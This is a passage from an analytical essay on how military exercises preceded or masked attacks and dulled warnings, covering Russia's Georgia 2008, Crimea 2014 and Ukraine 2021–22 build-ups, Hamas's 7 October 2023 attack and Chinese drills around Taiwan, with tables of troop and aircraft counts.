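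Belarus invited foreign observers to Zapad-2025 although, by its own figures, the exercise was too small to require it. According to BelTA's *Khrenin* (2025), Khrenin said the invitation had gone to all 56 other states in the Vienna Document. The Moscow Times' *US Military Officers Visit Belarus to Observe Zapad 2025 Exercises* (2025) mentions invitations to only nine NATO members, along with other countries. Representatives of 23 states came, and the only NATO members among them were the United States, Türkiye and Hungary. Poland and the Baltic states, the neighbours with most reason to worry, therefore had no observers there.

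The Belarusian government's website, Belarus.by (2025), lists 17 foreign military missions that watched the troops near the city of Borisov. Nine came from countries outside the OSCE, such as China, Iran, Cuba and Zimbabwe, and one came from Russia, which was taking part. Two American air force officers received what *The New York Times* called the best places on the viewing platform. According to Meduza (2025), Washington said it had accepted because of "recent productive bilateral engagements" with Belarus. The visit was a diplomatic courtesy, and the host chose what the guests saw. It could show that the activity at Borisov was an exercise, but it provided little information about the other 40 sites that Putin mentioned.

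Russia still invites such guests. In October 2026 its defence ministry said that about 200 delegates from 69 countries had viewed its newest weapons at Center-2026, an exercise in the Chelyabinsk region (Sputnik's *Delegates From 69 States View Russia's Newest Weapons at Center-2026 Drills* (2026)). An arms display attracts more people than an inspection but does not show how many troops are in the field. Belarus held another drill near the Polish and Lithuanian borders in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Belarus holds military drills near Polish and Lithuanian borders* (2026).

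### Asian agreements

Asia has no counterpart to the Vienna Document, but China and India signed an agreement in 1996 with similar rules for their disputed border. They agreed to avoid exercises of more than a division, about 15,000 troops, close to the line between their forces, and to give notice of any involving more than a brigade, about 5,000. There were no inspections. In the spring of 2020, Chinese troops who had been exercising in the region moved up to the line instead of going home. Twenty Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese soldiers died in a clash that June. India's foreign minister later said that Beijing had given five different explanations for the deployment.

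North and South Korea agreed in 2018 to stop field exercises and artillery practice near their border. The North renounced the agreement in November 2023, and the South suspended it entirely the following June. No agreement obliges China to announce its drills around Taiwan.

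## Russian exercises before the wars in Georgia and Ukraine

Russia held a large exercise next to Georgia three weeks before the two countries went to war in August 2008, and it began another the day before its soldiers moved on the Crimean capital in February 2014. It also held many exercises that were not followed by an attack. When Russian troops gathered around Ukraine in the spring of 2021, and again that autumn, the governments watching them had precedents for both outcomes.

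### Georgia, 2008

On 15 July 2008 Russia's North Caucasus Military District began Kavkaz-2008, an exercise with about 8,000 personnel from the army, the Interior Ministry and the border guards. According to Civil Georgia, a Georgian news service, a Russian officer said the troops would mainly practise a joint response to terrorism. The officer added that because tension was rising around Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that had broken away from Georgia, they would also work on "special peace enforcement operations" in the conflict zones.

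Georgia's Foreign Ministry called the exercise a continuation of Russia's aggressive policy, according to Civil Georgia's *Tbilisi Protests Russia's Military Exercises* (2008). The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, noted that Georgia had opened its own exercise with US troops near Tbilisi on the same day. A distant observer could have seen the two exercises as part of the same dispute.

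War broke out on the night of 7–8 August, and Moscow called its intervention an operation to force Georgia to make peace. DW's *Russian Presence Remains* (2008) reported that on 21 August combat units of Russia's 58th Army, which had exercised in July, were pulling back from around the Georgian town of Gori.

There is less evidence than many accounts suggest that Russian units stayed near the border between the exercise and the war. *Caucasus 2008*, an encyclopaedia article that relies on a 2018 paper by Malina Kaszuba, gives a figure of 80,000 troops who stayed in place or joined those who did, 60,000 of whom fought. That is ten times the size of the announced exercise, so most must have come from elsewhere. The 58th Army had its headquarters at Vladikavkaz, a short drive from Georgia, and would have been nearby even without the exercise. Because of Kavkaz-2008, Moscow probably had troops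 who were already out of barracks and had just rehearsed the task.

### Crimea, 2014

On 26 February 2014, days after Ukraine's pro-Russian president fled Kyiv, Russia began a snap exercise in its Western Military District, which borders Ukraine. The exercise also included an army from the Central Military District, airborne troops and long-range bombers. TASS's *Western and Central commands start massive redeployment* (2014) put the total at about 150,000 servicemen. The defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, denied any connection with the unrest in Ukraine. On 27 February, armed men without insignia seized government buildings in Simferopol, the Crimean capital.

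Such exercises had become familiar. Russia had held at least six snap checks in 2013, according to The Moscow Times' *Armed Forces Conducting Combat Readiness Drills* (2014), and Stratfor, a private intelligence firm, counted similar ones in the other military districts over the previous year and a half. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Putin sending message to Ukraine with Russian military drills?*, the Russian journalist Alexander Golts said this exercise was a conspicuously timed drill rather than a mobilization for war.

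Golts was right about the troops he was asked about, but other troops carried out the operation in Crimea. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) noted that the Southern Military District was the best placed to move into Crimea and had the highest readiness in the Russian forces, yet the district reported "business as usual". Meanwhile, Moscow advertised the size of the exercise further north. On this reading, the exercise worked as a diversion. Observers reacted strongly, but to the wrong district, so there is little sign that the earlier snap checks had made them less alert.

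Afterwards the Ukrainian command treated exercises with more suspicion. When Russia held another snap exercise near the border in February 2016, Russian officers told Ukraine that they were preparing for summer manoeuvres. *Sudden Massive Snap Exercise and Mobilization of Russian Forces* reported that General Viktor Muzhenko, the chief of Ukraine's General Staff, said his forces would be on the lookout anyway. Neither that exercise nor the others Russia held near Ukraine over the next five years led to an attack.

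### Two build-ups in 2021

In the spring of 2021 Russia moved troops towards Ukraine, calling this a surprise check of its southern and western forces and citing NATO activity as justification. Ukrainian sources estimated the force at up to 80,000 troops. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, called it the largest concentration on Ukraine's borders since 2014. Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, later said that Putin had clearly been considering military action on some level, possibly a limited incursion.

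Shoigu announced in late April that the troops were going home. Most did, but some stayed and others left equipment behind, which made a second mobilization easier, as The Intercept (2022) reported. President Biden met Putin in Geneva in June, and the White House believed the crisis was over. In July Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which some American officials took as a sign that his thinking had changed.

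Russia and Belarus held the Zapad-2021 exercise in September 2021. Russia claimed up to 200,000 participants, a figure that Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, call grossly inflated. Some of the best-known units stayed in Belarus afterwards with large stocks of ammunition, which worried British officials.

By early November about 90,000 Russian troops were near the border again, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022). Estimates kept rising through the winter.

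| Date | Troops | Who gave the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Up to 80,000 | Ukrainian sources |
| September 2021 | Up to 200,000 in Zapad-2021 | Russia, inflated |
| Early November 2021 | 90,000 | OPB |
| Early December 2021 | 70,000, with up to 175,000 possible by early 2022 | US intelligence |
| 30 January 2022 | About 100,000 | US ambassador to the OSCE |
| Early 2022 | Over 150,000 | Estonian foreign intelligence |
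| 18 February 2022 | 169,000 to 190,000 | US ambassador to the OSCE |

These counts do not all cover the same forces. The 18 February total included Russian-backed separatists and internal security troops, and the drop between November and December almost certainly reflects a difference in counting. The April and early November totals were so close that nobody could tell from the numbers alone which build-up was the dangerous one.

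### What changed the American assessment

According to *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College study based on published Western sources, the Americans thought the evidence from the April build-up pointed to intimidation, but by mid-October they thought the second build-up pointed to a huge offensive on several fronts.

US assessments of Russian exercises began to change with Zapad-2021. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the exercise's size a "pretty significant tell" because it was larger than the one in 2020. Size alone was weak evidence, since Russia rotates its main annual exercise among four military districts. The 2020 exercise had taken place in a different region with different forces. The staff who briefed General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the better argument that the mix of forces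 was also unusual.

Biden's advisers briefed him in mid-October using intercepted communications, reports from human sources, satellite photographs and Russian military maps. The Russians were stockpiling munitions, food and other supplies where their troops were deployed. Milley expected an attack in winter, when the frozen ground would support tanks. Two forces would take Kyiv from the north within days, a third would advance west to the Dnieper river and a fourth would come out of Crimea. A minority of officials still thought the build-up was meant to intimidate.

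Satellites could not have shown most of this. Former intelligence officials told The Intercept that Washington had probably not tapped Putin's own communications and had relied partly on those of other officials. As Putin issued orders, more people had to know about them and pass them on. Sadat had faced the same problem in 1973 and had told his commanders only in the last days before the war. Putin also kept his plans from many of his officials and soldiers, but his operation was much larger and took much longer to prepare.

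Later satellite images showed the arrival of the support units that an invading army needs, much as the Niemen exercise had supplied the missing rear services in 1968. By February, the Russians were also moving medical supplies, including blood, to the border. Stored blood near a front is much better evidence of a coming attack than the blood drives the KGB had looked for, because it spoils within weeks and an exercise rarely needs much of it.

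Even so, the Americans did not claim that Putin had decided to invade. William Burns, the CIA director, returned from Moscow in November convinced that he had, but in December Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said publicly that the intelligence did not show a decision. That remained the official position into January. Like Western analysts in August 1968, the Americans could see an army that was ready but no order to use it. This time, though, the analysts said they expected the leader to decide late.

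### Persuading the allies

At the end of October Biden described some of the intelligence to the British, French, German and Italian leaders. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. Haines gave NATO's ambassadors in Brussels a fuller account in mid-November. French and German officials answered that Russia would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had in place. Others assumed that the build-up was an exercise, as Moscow said, or an attempt to frighten Kyiv, and some feared that a strong response would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. The ambassadors from Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states accepted her assessment.

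After a month of briefings, the Americans stopped trying to settle the disagreement over the intelligence before acting, and the allies agreed to start planning in case it was right. According to Jones, the American officials remembered that Russia had taken Crimea in 2014 before anyone could respond. They saw the earlier exercise as a reason to start planning sooner.

American officials also gave *The Washington Post* a declassified map, which it published on 3 December with their estimate that Russia had about 50 battalion tactical groups near Ukraine and might bring in 50 more. Each group is a self-contained unit of several hundred soldiers. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that Britain had independently verified the American assessment. This agreement was stronger evidence than the agreement between American and Israeli analysts in 1973, although Britain and the United States share so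 much intelligence that their conclusions were only partly independent.

### February 2022

Russian troops had been arriving in Belarus for weeks when the Allied Resolve exercise began there on 10 February. NATO expected about 30,000 of them. Moscow and Minsk said the exercise would end on 20 February and the troops would leave.

On 15 February 2022 the Russian defence ministry announced that some units near Ukraine had completed their exercises and were returning to base. Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu's similar announcement in April 2021 had been largely true, so there was some reason to believe this one. Lieutenant General Jim Hockenhull, the head of British defence intelligence, publicly rejected it, saying he had seen no evidence of a withdrawal and that Russia was still adding forces. Commercial satellite companies were selling pictures of the same camps, so journalists could check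 his claim.

On 18 February Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack within days, and that the attack could include Kyiv (Michigan Public, 2022). Two days later, when Allied Resolve was due to end, the Belarusian defence minister announced that the Russian troops would stay because of growing tension in eastern Ukraine. Soviet troops had also made excuses for staying after Šumava, but Moscow then still hoped to get its way by pressure. This time Russia invaded four days after the announcement, and its columns from Belarus outnumbered the Ukrainian defenders north of Kyiv by about twelve to one.

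Ukrainian analysts had seen the build-up in the north and classed it as a diversion rather than an exercise, because the force was too small to surround Kyiv and the ground it faced was bad for an offensive. They expected the main attack in the Donbas, the eastern region where Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed separatists since 2014. The Allied Resolve exercise gave Russia a pretext for putting an army in Belarus, but the assumption that the main attack would come in the Donbas did more to weaken Kyiv's defence.

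### Dates that passed without an attack

Western governments also had to estimate when the attack would come, and they were wrong several times. Officials thought an invasion was likely on 20 January. Biden told allies that it could happen on 16 February, and other sources expected it before the Winter Olympics closed on 20 February. The errors shrank from 35 days to eight and then to four, but nobody could know this until Russia invaded on 24 February. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, was already calling the warnings "hysteria" in January.

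RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* noted shortly before the invasion that critics of the warnings were invoking the boy who cried wolf. The warnings also hurt Ukraine's economy, by more than $15 billion according to one estimate, and Zelensky asked Biden in January to "calm down the messaging". Unlike Israel, which had paid for its own false alarm in May 1973, Ukraine was paying for other governments' warnings before it had mobilized.

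The missed dates did not weaken the official warnings from Washington and London. Blinken kept saying that an invasion could come "at any time", a warning that a day without an attack could not disprove. After 16 February the Americans became more definite, partly because troop numbers were rising and they were receiving more specific intelligence, including a report that Russian commanders had orders to go ahead.

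Published accounts do not establish whether Moscow intended to attack on any of the earlier dates. If it did and then postponed, the warnings of January and mid-February were correct when given but lost credibility when the attack was delayed, like those the Dutch received in the winter of 1939–40. Gustafson and colleagues conclude more generally that a government that warns too readily will have its next warning ignored, while one that waits for certainty may warn too late to be useful.

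### What the doubters said afterwards

Most officials who had wrongly doubted that Russia would invade said they had thought an invasion would be foolish. Few said they had been misled by the quiet end to the spring build-up, though it would have been a convenient excuse. This suggests that the build-up did not cause their doubt.

General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said in March 2022 that the Americans had forecast an attack, while his own services thought that conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. French intelligence changed its assessment on the evening before the invasion, after seeing material from allies. General Eric Vidaud, the head of French military intelligence, lost his post that March, reportedly over inadequate briefings on the threat. His successor later said that the service had understood the build-up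 clearly since the Zapad-2021 exercise but had not known when or how an attack would come. It had expected Russia at least to wait for better weather.

These statements are self-serving, since a reasonable argument about costs sounds better than inattention. But they match what French and German officials had told Haines in November. Before the war, one European official also said he still refused to believe in an invasion because it "would be such a mistake by Putin". Gustafson and colleagues call this mirror imaging, the habit of assuming that an adversary weighs costs as one would.

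Two careful analysts can draw very different conclusions from the same evidence if they start with different views of what the adversary wants. Suppose the autumn build-up was ten times as likely if Putin meant to invade as if he was bluffing. An analyst who initially put the chance of invasion at one in four should raise it to about 77%, while one who started at one in fifty should raise it to about 17%. Desensitization would lower the likelihood ratio instead of the starting estimate. If repeated harmless build-ups had cut that ratio from ten to two, the first analyst would reach only 40% and the second 4%. The French and German explanations mostly concern their starting estimates of Putin's intentions.

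The doubters were largely right that Russia would suffer heavy losses, and right that the invading force was too small to occupy Ukraine. American officials estimated in August 2023 that Russia had suffered about 300,000 casualties, including 120,000 dead. The Americans, who predicted the invasion, expected Kyiv to fall within days, and Berrier later admitted that he had misjudged Ukraine's will to fight. Putin also expected a quick victory. The two American judgements may have reinforced each other, since it is easier to believe that a leader will start a war if one expects him to win it quickly.

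Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, came closest to describing a cry-wolf effect. He had reportedly told Burns that there would be no invasion, and he was in Kyiv for talks when it began. In May 2023 he said that the British and Americans had been "a little more courageous" in their assessments and had got the timing right after getting it wrong before. He seems to have meant the predicted dates that passed without an attack in the weeks before the invasion, though he may also have meant the spring of 2021. He did not say that those mistakes had caused his own doubt.

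The false alarm that did the most harm to the American warnings about Ukraine may have been the one about Iraq. The United States went to war there in 2003 over weapons that did not exist, and Jones writes that Biden's officials knew this had damaged their credibility. In Brussels, some allies questioned the reliability of the intelligence and asked for more proof, which the Americans could not fully give without exposing their sources. This was a cry-wolf effect, but it came from doubts about the people giving the warning rather than from Russian exercises.

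The evidence of desensitization is better in Kyiv. In early November 2021 the Ukrainian defence ministry described the build-up as part of a pattern in which Russia moved and massed units to keep up tension and put pressure on its neighbours. That was accurate for the previous seven years. Zelensky later told journalists, "At the time we thought these were threats", and an intelligence adviser close to him believed until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. Because Russia had repeatedly made such threats without acting on them, it was easy to mistake the build-up for another one.

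Zelensky had other reasons to play down the danger, so his public statements do not reliably show what he believed. He said afterwards that chaos before the invasion would have driven people out of the country and let the Russians "devour us". He had also complained that the American warnings lacked detail and that Washington would have sent better weapons if it had believed them. Kuleba, the Ukrainian foreign minister, asked American officials for specifics in mid-November and got none.

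Those who had watched Russian exercises longest had generally not grown used to them. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said on 20 November 2021 that Russia was using Zapad-2021 as a screen for an attack in January or February. The exercise had ended two months earlier, but units and ammunition from it remained. Valery Zaluzhny, the commander-in-chief, pressed for faster mobilization but met what he called political barriers. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which had followed these exercises for years, wrote that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February and that only a political decision would then be needed to start it.

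## Hamas's drills before 7 October 2023

At 06:29 on 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that had governed the Gaza Strip since 2007, fired a barrage of rockets at southern Israel, and some 5,000 fighters began to break through the border fence. They killed about 1,200 people, mostly civilians, and took 251 hostages. Israeli officers had spent the night discussing at least five unusual signs from Gaza. They played down the first sign that had worried them, largely because it had appeared before without an attack following.

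Most of the evidence about that night comes from organisations that investigated themselves. The army published its inquiries in February 2025. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency and its main service for spying on Hamas, published a summary of its own the following week. The army's investigators did not examine the political leadership. The Shin Bet's investigators criticised government policy, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office replied that the agency's chief should have woken him. According to Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, a panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman finished reviewing 25 army inquiries in November 2025. Military censors cleared further details in 2026.

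### Rehearsals in plain view

Israel obtained one version of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and another in 2022, according to Connecticut Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), a report on the Shin Bet inquiry. The plan, which Israelis called Jericho Wall, provided for a mass ground invasion. Military intelligence dismissed such an invasion as beyond Hamas's ability. According to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, had never heard of the plan.

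Hamas practised much of the attack beforehand. Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, described one exercise in a report titled "Detailed End-to-End Raid Training". Fighters rehearsed entering a mock Israeli outpost and taking over its synagogue, communications headquarters and soldiers' quarters. According to Lawfare, the report warned that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages. Junior members of the unit say that senior officers ignored it. When a sergeant insisted that the plan no longer existed only on paper, a lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded imaginary.

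Other rehearsals were public. Between December 2020 and September 2023, Hamas and other armed groups in Gaza held four joint exercises called Strong Pillar and published film of fighters storming mock-ups of Israeli positions. According to Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*, Hamas also produced a television series, *The Free Fist*, with scenes much like the later attack. This publicity made it easy to take the exercises for propaganda.

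The army's intelligence officers already believed Hamas would not launch a mass invasion before most of these exercises took place, so repetition probably did not cause that belief, though it may have helped to preserve it. The army's 19-page report of February 2025 listed training exercises among the signs that officers had misread, as Izso and Tawfeeq report in *Investigation highlights Israeli intelligence failures in lead-up to Hamas’ October 7 attack*.

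Hamas also organised riots at the fence on Fridays throughout the summer of 2023. On 29 September Egyptian and Qatari mediators helped arrange an understanding that ended them. Sada El-Balad's *ليلة العمى* ("Night of Blindness") gives this date in its summary of an investigation by the Israeli journalist Avi Issacharoff. The following Friday, 6 October, was so quiet that a duty intelligence officer had nothing to put in his daily report. Some commanders left the area for the first time in weeks, and others brought their children to base for the holiday of Simchat Torah, according to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. They relaxed because the riots had stopped, much as Washington had in August 1968 when Soviet troops left Czechoslovakia.

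### The night of 6–7 October

The activation of Israeli SIM cards was the sign that attracted the most attention. Hamas's elite force, the Nukhba, kept these cards so that its fighters could communicate and broadcast from inside Israel. Ilnai (2026) reports in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* that the cards had reached Gaza through a long and expensive Shin Bet operation. The agency could trace a card only after it was switched on.

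| Time | What Israel learned | How officials responded |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | Dozens of Israeli SIM cards go live in Gaza | Intelligence officers reassure commanders that this has happened many times |
| About midnight | Hamas activates the underground command centre of Muhammad Deif, its military chief | The army diverts a drone, which cannot confirm that Deif is there |
| 01:00 | Hamas is making emergency preparations, but with signs of restraint | The Shin Bet judges that Hamas does not want an escalation |
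| During the night | Hamas uncovers rocket-launching shafts and moves anti-tank forces | Officers suspect routine checks or fear of an Israeli strike |
| 03:03 | Phone networks of several Hamas brigades are active | The Shin Bet tells other agencies that this "could point to Hamas offensive activity" |

Around midnight Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, and his intelligence chief considered whether the cards indicated an exercise, an unspecified minor attack, or an attempt by at most a few dozen men to cross the fence in a few places. They scheduled a fuller discussion for 10:00, then moved it up to 03:00, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Timeline probes October 6, hours leading up to October 7 massacre*.

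Officers also had a plausible reason for Hamas to be nervous, because leaks from a recent cabinet meeting suggested that Israel might assassinate senior Hamas figures. This would explain why Deif went underground and why his rocket crews were getting ready, but it explains less well why fighters switched to phones that they would need inside Israel. An exercise could explain the phones, but it would give Deif less reason to go underground. An attack explained all the signs. Ynet's *October 7* reports that officials judged the signs one by one and found a reassuring explanation for each.

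They also had reason to feel reassured, since other evidence suggested that Hamas was keeping to its routine. Their sources were poor, however. Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's field operatives well before the war, so nobody heard the fighters collecting their weapons. At about 23:22, officers in the unit also discovered that a system meant to warn of a large operation was not working, and it stayed down until 05:30.

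### What the commanders ordered

Halevi was awake that night because of an earlier warning that had come true. A few weeks before, his office had received a vague report that the Lebanese group Hezbollah meant to kill Moshe Ya'alon, a former defence minister. A bomb then went off on Ya'alon's usual cycling route. Halevi was angry that his staff had not woken him for the report, so they phoned him at 03:20 when the reports came in from Gaza. While he waited to speak to Finkelman, he wrote on a sheet of paper, "Do not think this is nothing."

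The scenarios on the paper were a landing at Zikim Beach, just north of Gaza, and an infiltration through a tunnel in the south. Halevi ordered reinforcements to both places, approved another drone and told Finkelman that if something happened, it would happen in the morning. Ilnai places their conversation at 03:30, while other accounts put it up to an hour later.

Very little of this changed the defence. Nobody sent troops to the tunnel. Finkelman found that a squad already went to the beach every morning, and he added no ground force. The squad did not engage the attackers, who killed 19 people at the beach that day. Avi Rosenfeld, who commanded the Gaza Division, obtained a small naval boat and told his brigades to stay away from the fence in the morning, because he expected, at worst, a roadside bomb or an anti-tank missile.

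Southern Command recalled its brigade commanders but left battalion commanders on leave. Finkelman asked for an extra battery of Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence system, but the air force did not provide one, according to Israel National News. The Shin Bet sent about a dozen men from an elite counter-terrorism team to the border, and Hamas killed many of them. No one raised even the lowest level of intelligence alert. The army sent a summary to the operational phones of the prime minister's and defence minister's military secretaries but did not check that anyone had read it.

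Commanders were trying to hide from Hamas that they knew about the cards. Shlomi Binder, then head of the army's Operations Division, phoned a senior air force officer at 03:30, told him of the signs and asked him to avoid anything conspicuous. The officer went back to sleep until the sirens woke him three hours later. Halevi had spent much of his career collecting intelligence and had developed a way to use it without exposing its source, which included telling field commanders only part of what headquarters knew.

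The mobilization of May 1973 had cost Israel mostly money, but an alert in 2023 risked exposing an intelligence source. If Hamas had noticed an alert and replaced the SIM cards, Israel might have lost its best chance of detecting the next attack. Officers who expected at most a small raid had less reason to take that risk. The army's investigators concluded that units could have become more ready without exposing the source.

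### Drills, feints or abandoned attacks

Israeli officials had seen SIM cards activated before, including at Passover 2022, and had interpreted this as a Hamas exercise. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) sometimes held exercises in response. "Hamas drilled, the IDF drilled," a senior officer said in JNS's *How Israel’s brightest minds failed to sound the alarm*.

The published evidence does not suggest that the activations were feints. Hamas could have used the cards to dull Israel's response only if it knew that the Shin Bet was watching them. Israeli commanders were so careful that night because they thought Hamas did not know, and nothing published since contradicts them. According to the army's investigators, Hamas tried to deceive Israel in a different way, by giving the impression that it wanted calm and cared mainly about governing Gaza.

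Some of the earlier alarms may have been attacks that Hamas abandoned. In 2026 military censors allowed Israeli media to report that Hamas had sent its fighters a coded sequence of emojis before the 7 October attack, telling them to switch to Israeli SIM cards. Army investigators found the sequence on captured phones. According to a second JNS report, they concluded that Hamas had used the same sequence before two large-scale attacks that it planned but did not carry out, in September 2022 and April 2023. Hidabroot, an Israeli religious outlet, attributes the cancellations to disagreements within Hamas, but no stronger source confirms this.

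*IDF’s Oct. 7 probes show it misread Hamas for years* (2025), a *Times of Israel* article available from BarkGrowlBite, reports that the Israeli army believes Hamas decided on a large attack in April 2022, was 85% ready by that September, and chose 7 October in May 2023. This timeline is consistent with a cancelled attempt in April 2023, which would explain why Hamas needed a new date a month later. But the code alone is weak evidence, because a realistic rehearsal would use the real code. The Israeli assessment was also made after the war had begun, and nobody has published a Hamas order to attack on either of the earlier dates.

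The Shin Bet said it had discounted the cards in 2023 partly because a similar number had gone live at the same time a year earlier. If the army is right about September 2022, the Shin Bet may have treated a real plan as a reassuring precedent. The Dutch warnings of 1939–40 lost credibility in the same way. Published accounts do not establish that the cards of autumn 2022 were the ones that Hamas's code had activated, but the timing is close.

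### How much repetition explains

The best evidence of desensitization is a summary that the Shin Bet's southern region sent out the night before the attack. It said that the activations were "not unusual", since Hamas had carried out similar tests the previous year. Because the summary recorded this reasoning at the time, investigators did not have to infer it afterward.

How much the precedents should have reassured officers depends on which ones they counted. According to Ynet's *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals*, officials noted during the evening that such activity occurred in Gaza every few weeks. The Shin Bet later compared the activity with a single occasion a year earlier.

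Suppose Hamas attempts a raid once in ten years and always activates the SIM cards first. If it also activates them harmlessly every four weeks, there are 130 false alarms for each raid, and an activation has about a 0.8% chance of preceding a raid. If only activations as large as this one count, and one of these a year is harmless, the chance is about 9%. A 9% chance would justify bringing back the battalion commanders, even for a small raid.

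Accounts conflict on how many SIM cards were activated. The Jewish Chronicle ran the headline *Just before October 7, thousands of Israeli sim cards activated in Gaza* (2024), but the army and the Shin Bet said that there were only dozens, and that these had been active in earlier events. The Shin Bet later gave the number as 45, switched on gradually from the evening of 5 October. But Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) describes far more cards over a wider area than in earlier activations. Both accounts could be true if most earlier activations were small and the one in autumn 2022 was an exception.

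Repetition does not explain why Israeli officials expected such a small attack. They thought that the cards were for 10 to 20 infiltrators at two or three points on the fence. DW reported that military planners had allowed for a ground invasion at up to eight points, whereas Hamas had more than 60 routes. The army believed that it had deterred Hamas in a short war in May 2021, and that its intelligence and the fence would stop a large invasion, although its engineers had designed the fence to control protests and small incursions (Jewish Insider, *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy*, 2025). The Shin Bet expected any major attack to come from several fronts at once, and believed that Hamas was focused on stirring up violence in the West Bank.

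That belief also affected where the army put its troops. On 5 October it moved two commando companies from near Gaza to the West Bank. The Gaza Division had 671 soldiers on duty for the holiday, so the attackers outnumbered them by about seven to one. With a full alert, the soldiers would have been awake and in position, but they would still have been badly outnumbered.

The Shin Bet's investigators deny that the agency underestimated Hamas. Israel Hayom's *Failure in handling intelligence* (2025) quotes them as saying they found a "deep understanding of the threat". They blame the government for buying calm, which let Hamas build up its forces, and for being reluctant to strike first. Buying calm may well have made Hamas stronger, but it does not explain why an agency with this understanding expected so few infiltrators.

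If Hamas had never activated the cards before, the officers would probably have taken them more seriously, but only as a sign of a small raid. According to Fabian's *IDF identified Deif, other top Hamas commanders entering tunnels*, the army's investigators similarly thought that senior officers with the full intelligence picture that night might have raised the alert for a pinpoint attack, but not for a war. Even an alert for a raid could have left the army better prepared for Hamas's first squads.

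The army's investigators judged the surprise worse than the one in 1973, and many of the same failures recurred. In both years Israel trusted that its enemy was deterred, and most of its soldiers were at home for a holiday. The Agranat Commission criticised Zeira for leaving special listening devices in Egypt switched off in 1973 for fear of exposing them, but Ilnai found that the army had still not adopted a doctrine for deciding when to risk a source. Israel had learned not to rely on military intelligence alone, so the Shin Bet also assessed the danger, but the two services shared the same assumptions and each was reassured by the other's calm. But in 1973 military intelligence discounted the Egyptian build-up because of the Concept, whereas in 2023 the Shin Bet discounted the SIM cards because Hamas had switched them on before.

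## China's drills around Taiwan

Unlike in the earlier cases, nobody knows yet whether an attack will follow the exercises around Taiwan. China claims the island, which has its own elected government and about 23 million people, and has never renounced the use of force to take it. Chinese aircraft and ships operate near Taiwan on most days, and between August 2022 and December 2025 China announced at least six large exercises there, none of which led to an attack.

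### From occasional flights to a daily report

Taiwan's defence ministry counts the Chinese military aircraft that enter its air defence identification zone, an area beyond a country's own airspace where its armed forces expect aircraft to identify themselves. The zone officially covers much of the Chinese coast, but the ministry doesn't count flights there, according to *2022 in ADIZ Violations*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Taiwan enforces the zone only to the east and south of the median line, an unofficial line down the middle of the Taiwan Strait. No treaty forbids flying into the zone.

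Chinese bombers first circled Taiwan in 2016, and such flights were initially rare. Entries into Taiwan's air defense identification zone became almost daily in late 2020, according to *China's military coercion of Taiwan*, by the Australian research institute ASPI. Taiwan's defense ministry began publishing regular reports on these entries in September 2020.

| Year | Aircraft entering the zone | Lower counts |
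|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 380 | |
| 2021 | 972 | 960 |
| 2022 | 1,738 | 1,597 |
| 2023 | 1,703 | 1,669 |
| 2024 | 3,615 | About 3,075 |
| 2025 | 3,764 | |

Published counts of aircraft entries differ most for 2024. *China sets new records in air-sea operations around Taiwan* (Kadidal, 2025) gives 3,615 for that year, as does ASPI. *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports a 22.4% rise in 2025, which implies about 3,075 in 2024. Measured from 3,615, the rise would be only 4%. On either count, entries roughly doubled in 2024 and stayed high. A report by Taiwan's ruling party, covered by the Taipei Times (2026), gives about 5,700 for 2025, but from 2023 its series appears to include every aircraft seen near the island, which would overstate the growth since 2020.

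In Lin and colleagues' monthly figures, entries averaged about 139 a month from January 2022 to April 2024 and fell as low as 64. After Lai Ching-te became president in May 2024, they averaged 319 and never fell below 209, so the quietest month under Lai was busier than the average month before him. Warship numbers also rose, from a monthly average of 156 to 221, and their lowest month rose from 104 to 190.

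The median line helped keep the two sides' forces apart for decades, although Beijing never recognised it. It stopped working as a boundary when Chinese forces began crossing it regularly in August 2022, according to *Taiwán*, an opinion column in El Mostrador. Jamestown Foundation's *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan's Airspace 2024* lists 240 days with crossings in 2021, 269 in 2022, 271 in 2023 and 313 in 2024. The 2021 figure does not fit with regular crossings starting in August 2022, and it may include flights into the south-western part of Taiwan's air defence identification zone that never crossed the line.

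More recent data come from the Taiwan Security Monitor, a tracking project at George Mason University. Its *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) counts 366 crossings in October 2024, 222 in October 2025 and 137 in October 2026. Even in October 2026, Chinese aircraft crossed the line on 16 of 31 days.

### Six large exercises

The first of the large exercises followed US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei in August 2022. China declared six exclusion zones around the island, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Sounding the Bugle* (2026), and fired ballistic missiles over it. Later exercises followed a meeting between Pelosi's successor and Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen; the inauguration of the next president, Lai Ching-te; Lai's National Day speech; and a record American arms sale to Taiwan.

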